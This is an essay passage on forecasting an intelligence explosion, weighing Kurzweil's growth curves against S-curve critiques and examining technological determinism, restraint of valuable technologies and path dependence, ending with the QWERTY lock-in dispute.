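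Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century, ranked by how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. They belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those used for the 1890 US census, telephone-style relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Computing speed for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law describes only the fifth paradigm. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

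A small mathematical model goes with the graph. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, *V* = *c*₁*W*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to power, d*W*/d*t* = *c*₂*V*. Putting the first equation into the second gives d*W*/d*t* = *c*₁*c*₂*W*, which is exponential growth. He then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising and the result is a "double exponential". (His algebra slips at this point. The solution he writes down has an exponent that rises only with the square of time, although the formula he fits to the 49 machines is a real double exponential.)

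The shape of the growth curve depends almost entirely on the second assumption. Suppose the easy ideas are found first, so that knowledge grows at a rate proportional only to the square root of computing power. If spending stays constant, *W* then grows with the square of time, and each doubling takes longer than the last. If the rate were instead proportional to the square of computing power, *W* would become infinite on a definite date. Kurzweil's assumption lies between these two, and he seems to have chosen it mainly because the resulting curve matches the past.

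### Curves that look alike at the start

Hyperbolic growth becomes infinite on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Its rate is proportional to the square of the growing quantity, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Exponential growth never has such a singularity, however steep it is. Kurzweil admits this, and says that his Singularity would look like a rupture only to people with present-day minds.

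All four curves in the following table start at 1. In each period, the linear curve gains 9 and the exponential curve grows tenfold. The S-curve begins at almost the same rate as the exponential but has a ceiling of 1,000. The hyperbolic curve reaches 1,000 in the third period.

| Period | Linear | Exponential | S-curve | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 1.5 |
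| 2 | 19 | 100 | 91 | 3 |
| 3 | 28 | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 37 | 10,000 | 909 | no value |

If *E* is the exponential's value, the S-curve's value is 1,000 ÷ (1 + 999/*E*). When the exponential reaches 10, the S-curve is less than 1% below it. At 100 the gap is still only 9%, which is easy to miss in real measurements, even though the S-curve is already about a tenth of the way to its ceiling and the exponential has no ceiling. People who take rapid AI progress seriously know this. *Technological forecasting*, a short article on the AI Alignment Forum, warns that an exponential is "indistinguishable" from the early stages of an S-curve.

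In the last column, the hyperbolic curve has only tripled after two periods and looks less dramatic than the straight line. Just after the third period it becomes infinite, which no real quantity can do, so growth would have to depart from the curve before then. Sceptics therefore can't use a slow start to rule out an explosion, and a fast start doesn't prove that growth will continue.

### Kurzweil and Modis

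Modis (2012), a longtime opponent of Kurzweil who came to forecasting from physics, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that apparent exponentials in nature always turn out to be S-curves. He bases this on a law of growth under competition, in which the growth rate is proportional to both the growth already achieved and the growth still to come. For example, rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly until they run short of grass. An exponential fit cumulative American oil production about as well as an S-curve did from 1859 to 1951, and the two fits diverged only after that.

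Modis calculates that an exponential runs 15% above its matching S-curve when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling. He thinks most readers would accept 15% as a clear difference, but it is barely visible on the logarithmic graphs that forecasters prefer. He also infers from oil, transistors and world population that a trend can grow at most fourteenfold after it begins to affect society seriously, which he considers too little to be alarming.

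That inference is weak. It comes from three cases, and Modis admits that deciding when a trend begins to have a serious effect is subjective. An S-curve also rules out only endless growth, while an intelligence explosion just has to be large and fast, and a factor of fourteen might be enough for that. If the pace of AI research rose fourteenfold before levelling off, ten years of work would take less than nine months. The tenfold acceleration that Chan and colleagues calculate would fit under that ceiling.

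Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked whether he had picked machines that suited his curve, Kurzweil replied that adding more machines only made the "cascade of 'S-curves'" clearer. Modis (2011), in *There Will Be No Singularity*, answered that such cascades have periods of slow growth between one curve and the next. He has since added that the whole chain sits inside a larger S-curve, which also levels off. The point about slow periods is a better objection than simply saying that growth has limits, because a ten-year lull would matter a great deal to a three-year forecast. But Modis would need a way to predict when the lull will come, and his record at this is poor.

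His forecast of American internet use shows the problem, since he expected it to stop at 72% and it later passed 90%. *The end of the internet rush* (Modis, 2005) put use at 68% of the population in the United States, 45% in Europe and 8% elsewhere, and declared the boom years over. By 2012 he thought that the United States had reached its ceiling and that the rest of the world outside Europe would rise from 18% to 33% in ten years, though he expected places such as China, India and Africa to go much higher eventually. An S-curve was a sensible choice, since a share of the population cannot exceed 100%, and the data seemed to come from the end of the curve, where such forecasts ought to be safest. Smartphones probably help explain why his ceiling was too low, as they gave people a new way to go online that the older figures could not reflect, which Kurzweil would call the next curve in the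 chain.

Modis claims a success in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, which returns to a list of turning points in the history of the universe. If they were arriving exponentially faster, three more should have occurred, in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he sees none. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, and he says it may be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Whether this is a success depends on which events count as turning points. If the arrival of language models is one, the S-curve's date is too late. Although Modis is Kurzweil's chief opponent, his date for a transformation involving AI is earlier than the mid-2040s, when Kurzweil expects the Singularity.

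In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) applied the S-curve to AI itself. They assumed that AI develops in waves and fitted the sum of three S-curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems between 1950 and 2023. The three curves fit the data much better than a single exponential does. According to their model, the current wave grew fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough.

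But the midpoint of the third wave falls after the last year of data, so Jin and colleagues had observed only the rising half of the curve and extrapolated the other half from the formula. They also tried a "log-periodic power law", a curve used to describe financial bubbles accelerating towards a critical date. On a standard measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better), the three S-curves scored 168.6 and the bubble curve 168.9. A curve that levels off and one that accelerates towards a crisis therefore describe the same seventy years almost equally well. A count of famous systems is also only a rough guide to capability, since one system may be able to do the work of a hundred earlier ones.

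### Fitting a curve and explaining it

People were making such forecasts long before there were computers. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal extraction doubled and proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology as a whole. Fisher and Severini tell how he later extended it to thought, which he believed to advance as regularly as a body obeying the laws of motion. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. (It is the one straight line in this dispute that a forecaster actually predicted, and it was vertical.)

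The year 2025 has passed, but Adams's argument was flawed from the start. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals gets very large but never becomes infinite, so he could not have derived his limit from the coal figures. He must have based it on his beliefs about thought, for which he had no comparable measurements. Coal was also a poor measure of technology, because a better engine burns less of it. Kline and Rosenberg report that an American power station needed seven pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s.

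Kurzweil and Modis have far better data than Adams, but they share some of his trouble. Fisher and Severini say of Modis's method that "the model assumes what it tries to explain", and the same could be said of the double exponential. With the rabbits, a farmer can measure how fast they breed and how much grass there is, and can then predict the ceiling before the population gets near it. The curve follows from causes that have been checked separately. Nobody has made the equivalent measurement of what limits AI progress. Anyone predicting an explosion or a plateau has to say what makes progress speed up or slow down, and find evidence for that apart from the curve. The argument from a research loop improves on Kurzweil's in this respect, since researchers can at least try to measure how much each part of the loop adds to the next.

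Historians would object to Kurzweil's graph for a different reason, that it reduces a tangled history to a single path. Asterisk's *What do Works in Progress and Social Text have in common?* calls the belief that science is "a linear march of progress" the "naive history of science". Kurzweil's path begins shortly after the Big Bang, passes through life, brains and human technology to the Singularity, and continues until intelligence has filled the universe. He calls the Singularity our "destiny". His law leaves the details open, requiring only that a new paradigm arrive when the old one is exhausted, but the direction and the order of the main stages are fixed.

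The 49 machines cannot establish that, because anyone who follows a single number, such as calculations per dollar, will get a single line, however many branches the history had. The line leaves out machines that nobody developed further and the purposes for which people might have wanted a different kind of computer. Adding more machines, as Kurzweil offered to do for Lanier, would still leave these out. New technologies also do not always replace old ones in order. Kline and Rosenberg point out that water power thrived in American industry for more than a century after James Watt improved the steam engine. Vacuum tubes still had uses in power transmission long after the transistor was invented.

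The 2026 forecasts assume much less than Kurzweil's cosmic history does. They require only one workable route from today's AI systems to systems that can improve AI without much human help. That route could exist even if history had many branches and other societies would never have taken it. Vinge claims that the singularity will happen if it can. That assumes more, because every route people might choose would have to lead to it.

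## Whether technology follows its own logic

Vinge's claim that nobody could prevent a singularity if one is possible is strong technological determinism. Strong determinists hold that inventions follow one another in an order people can't change, and that each stage of technology forces a particular social order on those who reach it. Weak determinists hold that existing knowledge, materials and competition make some developments much likelier than others, but that people keep some control over when technologies arrive, in what order, and for what purpose.

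Both versions combine a claim about how technology develops with a claim about how it affects society. The first claim matters more here because the forecast is about which machines will exist. Someone could expect an intelligence explosion without having an opinion about what kind of society would follow.

### One grand avenue

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) asked how much of technological determinism was defensible. He began with Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill a society with an industrial capitalist. He thought the steam-mill had to come after the hand-mill. In his view, societies that want productive technology travel along "one and only one grand avenue of advance", from hand-mills to steam, then to electricity and nuclear power, and they can't skip a stage.

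Heilbroner admitted that his evidence for a fixed order of technological development was only suggestive. He observed that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, and that scientists can say roughly what technology will be capable of in 25 or even 50 years. He also observed that most advances are small, and that nobody experimented with electricity in 1500 or tried to get power from the atom in 1700. He explained the order by arguing that people need both the knowledge to design a machine and the industries to make it. Hero of Alexandria had a small steam engine in antiquity, but a useful one needs large, accurately cast iron cylinders, and even James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit. Other industries must also be able to supply parts, which takes capital that a society accumulates slowly.

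Heilbroner then qualified his argument. Some societies hardly invent at all, and the rewards a society offers affect where its technology advances. Manufacturing with interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner called his position "soft determinism", a phrase borrowed from William James. He also thought determinism seemed most convincing in the period when markets had set technical change going and the public had hardly any means of controlling it.

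His argument gives only limited support to forecasters of an intelligence explosion. Technology could follow a single path slowly, and one of his three pieces of evidence is that it makes no sudden leaps.

In a footnote, Heilbroner quotes the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. Heilbroner took this clustering as a sign that inventions have common causes. But it also means that a society able to fly has many machines to choose from. Determinists usually list capabilities, such as flight, and see history following a single path, while their critics usually list designs and see many paths. This difference explains a good deal of their disagreement.

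### How the bicycle got its shape

The best-known case of social shaping is the early history of the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker 1984) uses it to show how interests, institutions and interpretations help decide which technologies people build. The paper's method comes from the sociology of science, where some researchers had adopted a rule of explaining true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, a sociologist can't say that physicists accepted X-rays because X-rays exist and rejected N-rays, a supposed discovery of 1903, because N-rays don't. Nor can a sociologist of technology say that a design won because it worked, since whether it worked, and for whom, is part of what needs explaining.

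The researcher starts by identifying the relevant social groups, whose members see the machine in a similar way. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, known as the Ordinary or penny-farthing, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. The pedals turned the front wheel directly, so a larger wheel carried the rider further with each turn, but a fall could be serious. The danger was part of the appeal for young men who wanted to show off, but it made the machine nearly useless to women and older men. Pinch and Bijker use the term interpretive flexibility for the way the same object could be an excellent bicycle to one group and a bad one to another. These views led to different designs. Builders who cared about speed enlarged the wheel, while others tried tricycles,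 smaller wheels or a seat further back.

Rosen (1993) explains in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that for some years many machines had an equal claim to the name of bicycle. One of them became *the* bicycle through closure, the process by which the groups involved stop disagreeing. Sometimes a manufacturer announces that a problem is solved, for instance by advertising a high-wheeler as safe, and enough people believe it. In other cases the problem changes. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university teaching notes, few people liked the air-filled tyre at first because it was ugly and awkward to make. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, which didn't bother sporting cyclists, but they wanted it once it turned out to be fast. By 1898, about nineteen years after the first low-wheeled designs with a chain, most people took the diamond frame and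 air tyres for granted.

The method's last step, connecting closure with the wider society, has drawn the most criticism. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, object that the method neglects structure and power, since the groups around a technology rarely have an equal say. The objection matters for AI because a few companies own much of the computing power needed to train the largest models, so their idea of a good system counts for more than a schoolteacher's. The historian Nick Clayton has also disputed some of the facts in the bicycle story, in an exchange with Pinch and Bijker.

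A determinist can accept most of the story and still argue that air tyres were faster than solid ones, however people interpreted them. Pinch and Bijker can answer that speed settled the matter only because enough people cared about racing. Both points seem right, and the argument about the tyre ended quickly once people had decided that winning races should count.

### Missiles and momentum

Social shaping seems much harder to show for nuclear missiles, since their makers would presumably all want accuracy. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined the guidance systems of American and Soviet missiles, which had become steadily more accurate for decades. He found that it took continual work to persuade governments that more accuracy was worth having, although many people thought missiles improved this way as a matter of course. The US Navy designed its first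 submarine missiles to threaten cities, which required only modest accuracy. Parts of the Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, which required much more. Guidance engineers, above all those at Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT, promoted the idea that they could supply it.

Missile accuracy kept improving for as long as powerful organisations wanted it to. Airliners used related guidance technology, but once it could bring a plane across an ocean, the airlines cared more about reliability and cost than about further gains in accuracy. So a steady trend can depend on a steady demand. This applies directly to the curves that Vinge and Kurzweil trust so heavily, though it doesn't make the curves false or mean that they are about to bend.

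The historian Thomas Hughes explained why such demand can outlive its original reasons. In his 1994 essay *Technological Momentum*, he argued that social shaping describes a technological system when it is young, and determinism describes it when it is older. A young system is easy to steer. As it grows, it acquires specialised factories, along with trained staff, suppliers and managers who need it to continue, and it begins to shape society more than society shapes it. One of his examples is the German chemical company BASF, which built high-pressure plants during the First World War to make nitrogen compounds for explosives. After the war, the company had too little work for its plants and engineers, so it used them to make methanol and then petrol from coal. Synthetic petrol was expensive, and in 1933 the larger combine that by then included BASF agreed with the Nazi government on a guaranteed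 market for it.

Momentum differs from lock-in, in which a technology's lead makes switching to a rival impractical, because a system can have momentum without having a rival. Hughes didn't think momentum was irresistible. AI has been gaining momentum in his sense, with data centres under construction and investors waiting for a return, so the ease with which people could have steered it in 2010 is weak evidence of how easily they could steer it now. But momentum only keeps a system moving, and is no reason to think that the system will speed up.

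### Winner's two complaints

Winner, who wrote about the tomato harvester, later applied this scholarship to predictions of superhuman machines. *Resistance Is Futile* (Winner, 2004) attacked the advocates of a "posthuman condition", in which redesigned people or intelligent machines would supersede present-day humans. The title is a line that the Borg, the half-mechanical conquerors in *Star Trek*, say to their victims. It fits Kurzweil rather well, because he looks forward to the Singularity and also calls it humanity's destiny. A person who wants something has an obvious motive for telling opponents that it's coming anyway. That motive doesn't show that the prediction is wrong, but it is a reason to ask for an argument that would convince someone who dreaded the outcome.

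Winner also criticized his own side. In an essay from about 2001, he complained that STS scholars seemed not to notice how few people outside their field shared their view of technology. "Just about everywhere else", people thought they could only scramble to catch up with it. He wrote that concepts like interpretive flexibility were useful for reconstructing choices people had already made, but seemed "distinctly impotent" when applied to the present. The historian G. Pascal Zachary quotes this in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) and thinks nothing fundamental has changed. His main example is the American senator Bernie Sanders, who describes AI as a force acting on society from outside, to which people can only respond with taxes, a shorter working week and other safeguards.

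Zachary's example also shows that determinism isn't confined to enthusiasts. Someone who wants guardrails on a technology may still assume that its course is fixed. Winner's second complaint is more damaging to critics of intelligence explosion predictions. A critic who says AI could turn out differently has to name the other outcome and the people who would have to want it. Making the same claim about the bicycle is easy in hindsight, because the abandoned designs are in museums.

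### The same invention twice

The best evidence that technology has some logic of its own is that unconnected people keep inventing the same things. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They concluded that when a culture has the necessary elements and enough able people, somebody will combine them.

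Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, draw a much stronger conclusion in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. They compare technological progress to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers only delay the water. They note that Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish, whose societies had been separate for over 10,000 years, both had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency and professional armies. More recently, they estimate, the computing power needed for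 a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

Lists of simultaneous inventions leave out things that people could have invented but didn't. Drago gives some examples in *Technocalvinism*. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. The Maya built raised roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but had no carts to use on them. A lack of draught animals may explain part of this, but Drago points out that people can push a wheelbarrow. Greek craftsmen built a geared astronomical calculator in the second century BC, and nothing as complex appeared again for well over a thousand years. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, adds penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, and nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although about 300,000 Americans a year were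 dying of bacterial illness around 1930.

So prerequisites are often in place for a long time before anyone uses them. GPT-4's two years and penicillin's eleven are both real, and a collection of either kind of case can be made as long as its collector likes. (Drago thinks that an answer which simply allows more time, on the ground that Mexico City has plenty of wheels today, would make the theory impossible to refute.)

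Simultaneous invention shows that a technology rarely depends on one person. If Bell hadn't invented the telephone, Gray would have. Likewise, a single researcher or company that refused to automate AI research would probably not delay it much. But simultaneous invention doesn't show that a technology would arrive even if everyone refused to develop it, since Bell and Gray both wanted to make a telephone.

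### Competition as the engine

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that military and economic competition explains why so many people keep wanting the same things. In his account, societies with more effective combinations of technology and social organisation conquer others, outgrow them or frighten them into copying. Over time, the surviving societies have the effective technologies, even if they would have preferred to live without them. This can happen without anyone intending it and without technology having a will of its own.

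Dafoe meant this partly to reconcile social shaping with the view that technology follows its own logic. Each account can be true at its own scale. A historian looking closely sees engineers arguing over designs and committees choosing for odd reasons, as social shaping describes. Over centuries, these disputes average out and the pressure of competition becomes visible.

Some evidence suggests that the pressure is real. Milner and Solstad (2021), in *Technological Change and the International System*, found that over the past two hundred years states adopted technology faster when power was spread among several countries than when it was concentrated in a few. Changes in concentration came before changes in adoption. Government programmes to promote new technology were also related to worries about foreign competition.

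These findings concern the adoption of existing technologies, while forecasts of an intelligence explosion concern a technology that doesn't exist yet. The findings also support determinism somewhat awkwardly, because if the distribution of power between states alters the speed of technical change, then technical change isn't running by itself. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit makes a related objection to Mechanize, arguing that humanity coordinates badly at present but could get better at acting together, and that a civilisation that acted on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop.

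A further difficulty is that Dafoe's selection works by conquest, growth and imitation, which may take generations, while the disputed forecasts are about the next few years. Over so short a period, the quarrelling engineers and odd committees the historian describes can matter a great deal. Competition is a good reason to think that somebody will eventually build a very useful machine, but a poor reason to expect it by a particular date.

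### Technologies that people left alone

Countries sometimes give up valuable technologies despite competition. Grace, who worries about AI risk and thinks slowing AI deserves serious thought, lists several that people have abandoned or held back because of doubts about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, the genetic modification of food, geoengineering, human cloning and much medical research. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries hardly pursue the genetic alteration of human embryos, though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. A scientist in China who edited babies' genes went to prison.

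Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. Barnett and colleagues reply that cases like hers prove little. Countries could restrain nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many states built them. Cloning would take decades to bring any advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. They argue that bans fail when a technology offers quick and overwhelming gains. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within a few years in the 1990s.

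Drago points out that the claim was originally about technology in general but now covers only technologies with a decisive advantage. If the only sign of a decisive advantage is that nobody managed to stop the technology, no example could ever count against the claim. But the claim can be tested, because economists can estimate the advantage beforehand, and a research group has tried to.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology and held back because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from them:

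- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate cooling of the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even the research.
- Nuclear power has spread since the 1950s, but Italy banned it, and American safety rules have raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
- Trials that deliberately infect volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until several vaccines had already passed ordinary trials.

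The sums at stake are enormous, so "nobody resists money" is plainly false as a general rule. But the group itself raises the main doubt, which is that it isn't clear who could have collected the money. A company that cooled the planet couldn't bill everyone, and most of the health benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power would go to people who never paid for it. AI companies, however, can charge their customers, and a company that automated its own research would keep much of the gain. None of the three cases involves a firm giving up such profits while its rivals stood ready to take them.

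AI differs in other ways that make restraint harder. The taboo on geoengineering research depended on a small scientific community, and when the editor of a leading climate journal broke it, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI research already has a huge workforce. Inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor, but a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Two reactors are about twice as risky as one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everybody. A level of restraint that counts as a triumph for nuclear power could therefore be useless for AI. Forecasting involves a similar point, since the loop needs to run in only one place to cause an intelligence explosion.

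Two points support Grace's view. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, quoted in *List #1*, thinks that people probably underestimate how often restraint happens, because technologies that nobody deployed leave fewer records and are hard to study. Grace also objects to treating any delay short of forever as no delay at all. Thirty years without strep A trials would have made a forecast of a vaccine within three years badly wrong, even if a determinist could dismiss the gap as a minor obstacle because it didn't rule out the vaccine for good.

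Restraint can also slow a technology by giving its builders less practice. Until about 1970, the cost of nuclear plants fell by a steady fraction each time total capacity doubled. Then opposition and regulation reduced the number of plants built, so builders learned less and costs stopped falling, which made the plants still less attractive. AI Impacts is very unsure whether limits on the use of AI would slow it in the same way. An AI company can test and improve a system by using it in its own research without selling it, which a reactor company can't do.

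### Choosing the order

Bostrom, a serious forecaster of superintelligence, accepts only a limited determinism. His technological completion conjecture, proposed in *Superintelligence*, holds that if scientific and technological effort doesn't effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This resembles Mechanize's valley floor, but it is conditional and gives no date, so reaching superintelligence in 3000 would satisfy it as well as reaching it in 2030. It also concerns capabilities rather than particular designs, so it leaves all of Gilfillan's 21 flying machines open.

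Bostrom also defends a principle he first put forward in 2002, called differential technological development. He argues that because people will probably get both dangerous and protective technologies eventually, they should slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones. His early example was nanotechnology, where he wanted defences in place before many states could build weapons. For AI, the aim would be to learn how to control a superintelligent system before anyone builds one. This advice would be pointless if the order of inventions were fixed, so Bostrom can't be a determinist about that order, whatever he believes about which technologies people will eventually develop.

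Drago thinks people have often followed such advice, and his best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors who worried about the climate paid for solar and wind power long before either could compete with coal, and kept supporting them until they could. He also mentions the Apollo programme, which pushed rocketry far ahead of what the market would have paid for, and AI itself. Wealthy donors started OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return, and Google published its design for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, although secrecy might have been more profitable.

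The renewable energy case is convincing, though the change took decades and coal is still burned. If a few unusual decisions brought advanced AI forward by many years, as Drago believes, then human choice has so far made an intelligence explosion more likely to come soon. All his cases also involve speeding up a technology, which a willing minority can do by funding it. Holding back a profitable technology requires the agreement of nearly everyone able to build it.

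Forecasters differ widely on determinism. Vinge and Kurzweil come close to the strong form, and Barnett and colleagues state it outright. Bostrom accepts a weak form, and Grace barely accepts even that. How strongly forecasters believe in determinism does not predict how sudden a change they expect. Barnett and Erdil, for example, think that where technology ends up is fixed, yet they are among the better-known doubters of an explosion driven by AI research. They argued in March 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary jobs and that people overrate the automation of research.

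Strong determinism is false as a theory of history, unless its defenders allow it so much time that nothing could refute it. The weak form withstands the criticism, and the critics' own cases support it. The claim that an intelligence explosion is *certain* depends on the strong form or something close to it. The claim that the loop could run if people kept building it depends on neither form. A forecast with a date also depends on at least one capable developer continuing until then.

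### When rivals want the same thing

A technology that could have developed differently can still arrive quickly, though critics sometimes argue as if contingency were a reason to expect slow progress. The bicycle's design took nineteen years to settle while riders disagreed about what a bicycle was for, but the air tyre spread fast once they agreed that bicycles should be quick. Missile accuracy improved for decades because the people who chose to pursue it kept doing so. Contingency affects which goal people adopt. Once they have adopted one, having many possible designs may even help them reach it, since a rival can try another route when the first is blocked.

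Many AI companies now want systems that can do AI research, so a critic who expects slow progress needs a further reason. One possibility is that the companies share an obstacle. If they all use similar methods and buy chips from the same few suppliers, they may all get stuck on the same problem, as steam engine builders in Heilbroner's example did on making iron cylinders, and competition won't solve it any sooner. Or the companies might lose interest in the goal, as the airlines did in extra accuracy.

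The rivals might also stop. Suppose there are five, and each has an even chance of giving up within some period. If they decide independently, the chance that all five give up is one in 32. This is why a pause by a single company, such as OpenAI's in 2026, need not delay the field for long. If a common cause such as a law, a financial crash or a frightening accident determines what they all do, the chance could be close to one in two. Bell and Gray's example is about independent decisions, but the restraints that Heninger investigated mostly worked through common causes. Italy's ban on nuclear power bound every Italian utility at once, but neighbouring France went on building reactors.

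## How early choices fix later paths

AI companies may share a method only because somebody adopted it first. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including accidental ones. It can lead to lock-in, where switching is impractical even when a better method exists. If AI companies are locked into a method that can't produce machines able to take over AI research, an intelligence explosion could be a long way off, however hard the companies compete.

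### Two technologies and a queue of buyers

The economist Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The article took six years and 14 rewrites to get into print, according to IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the first version.

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, are replacing an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose immediately and cannot switch later. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology improves as more people buy it, because its builders learn from how it is used. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers.

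Suppose each buyer prefers one of two technologies, A or B, and values it 5 units more than the other. Every earlier buyer of a technology also adds 1 unit to its value. At first people follow their tastes, and A's lead over B is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each purchase. When A leads by 5, a buyer who prefers B finds the two equally good, and we can assume this buyer still chooses B. Once A leads by 6, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so everyone chooses A from then on. The same happens with B if it gets 6 ahead.

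Let *T*(*d*) be the average number of further buyers before lock-in when A's lead is *d*. The next buyer is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one, so *T*(*d*) = 1 + ½*T*(*d* + 1) + ½*T*(*d* − 1), and *T* is zero when either technology leads by 6. Solving this gives *T*(*d*) = 36 − *d*², or 36 buyers from a level start. Each technology is equally likely to win from that start, but early luck matters a lot. A's chance of winning is (*d* + 6)/12, so if the first three buyers all happen to prefer A, its chance rises from 50% to 75%.

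Lock-in can also favour the worse technology. Suppose everyone has the same tastes, A starts at 10 units and gains 1 with each buyer, and B starts at 8 but would gain 3. Each buyer sensibly chooses A because it is worth more at the time, and each purchase widens its lead. After ten buyers A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 38 if they had all chosen it.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), the first version of the article, suggested that petrol cars might be a real case. Petrol gained its decisive edge over steam in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam car could weigh about the same as a petrol car and cost no more to fuel.

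Arthur also described cases where lock-in doesn't happen. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as builders use up the best dam sites, so buyers turn to its rivals, and the technologies end up sharing the market regardless of early luck. Two technologies can also share a market if both stop improving with use.

An observer who knows everybody's tastes can be sure that either A or B will win, but can't predict which. This is a problem for anyone forecasting a particular design of AI, but less of one for someone who predicts only that some design will get far ahead.

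### The keyboard story

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economic historian Paul David, made the QWERTY keyboard the stock example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had built a typewriter whose type bars jammed when struck in quick succession. He spent years rearranging the keys to make jams rarer, and the arms maker Remington began manufacturing the machine in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States can't have had many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival typewriters without type bars soon appeared, and some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

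David gave three causes. A typist's skill was useful only on a machine with the layout they had learned. As more typists learned QWERTY, more employers had reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave more typists a reason to learn the layout. Retraining typists was costly, whereas manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so they adapted the machines to the typists. David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He based this on US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard patented by August Dvorak, in which faster typing supposedly repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

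Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's keyboard. They had trouble finding the Navy study, as they recount in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), but a copy turned up at an organisation called Dvorak International. In the study, 14 typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75% faster, while 18 typists given more training on QWERTY became 28% faster. But the study measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the early tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost in half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, had apparently run the experiment himself.

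A later government test, described in *Dvorak keyboard layout*, compared retrained typists with QWERTY typists of equal ability and found no benefit from switching. Critics have called that test biased too, but in the opposite direction. In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to produce lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets, and concluded that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). The argument continues in Galbraith and Kay's *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (2025), which blames David's article for entrenching many people's misconceptions about the keyboard.

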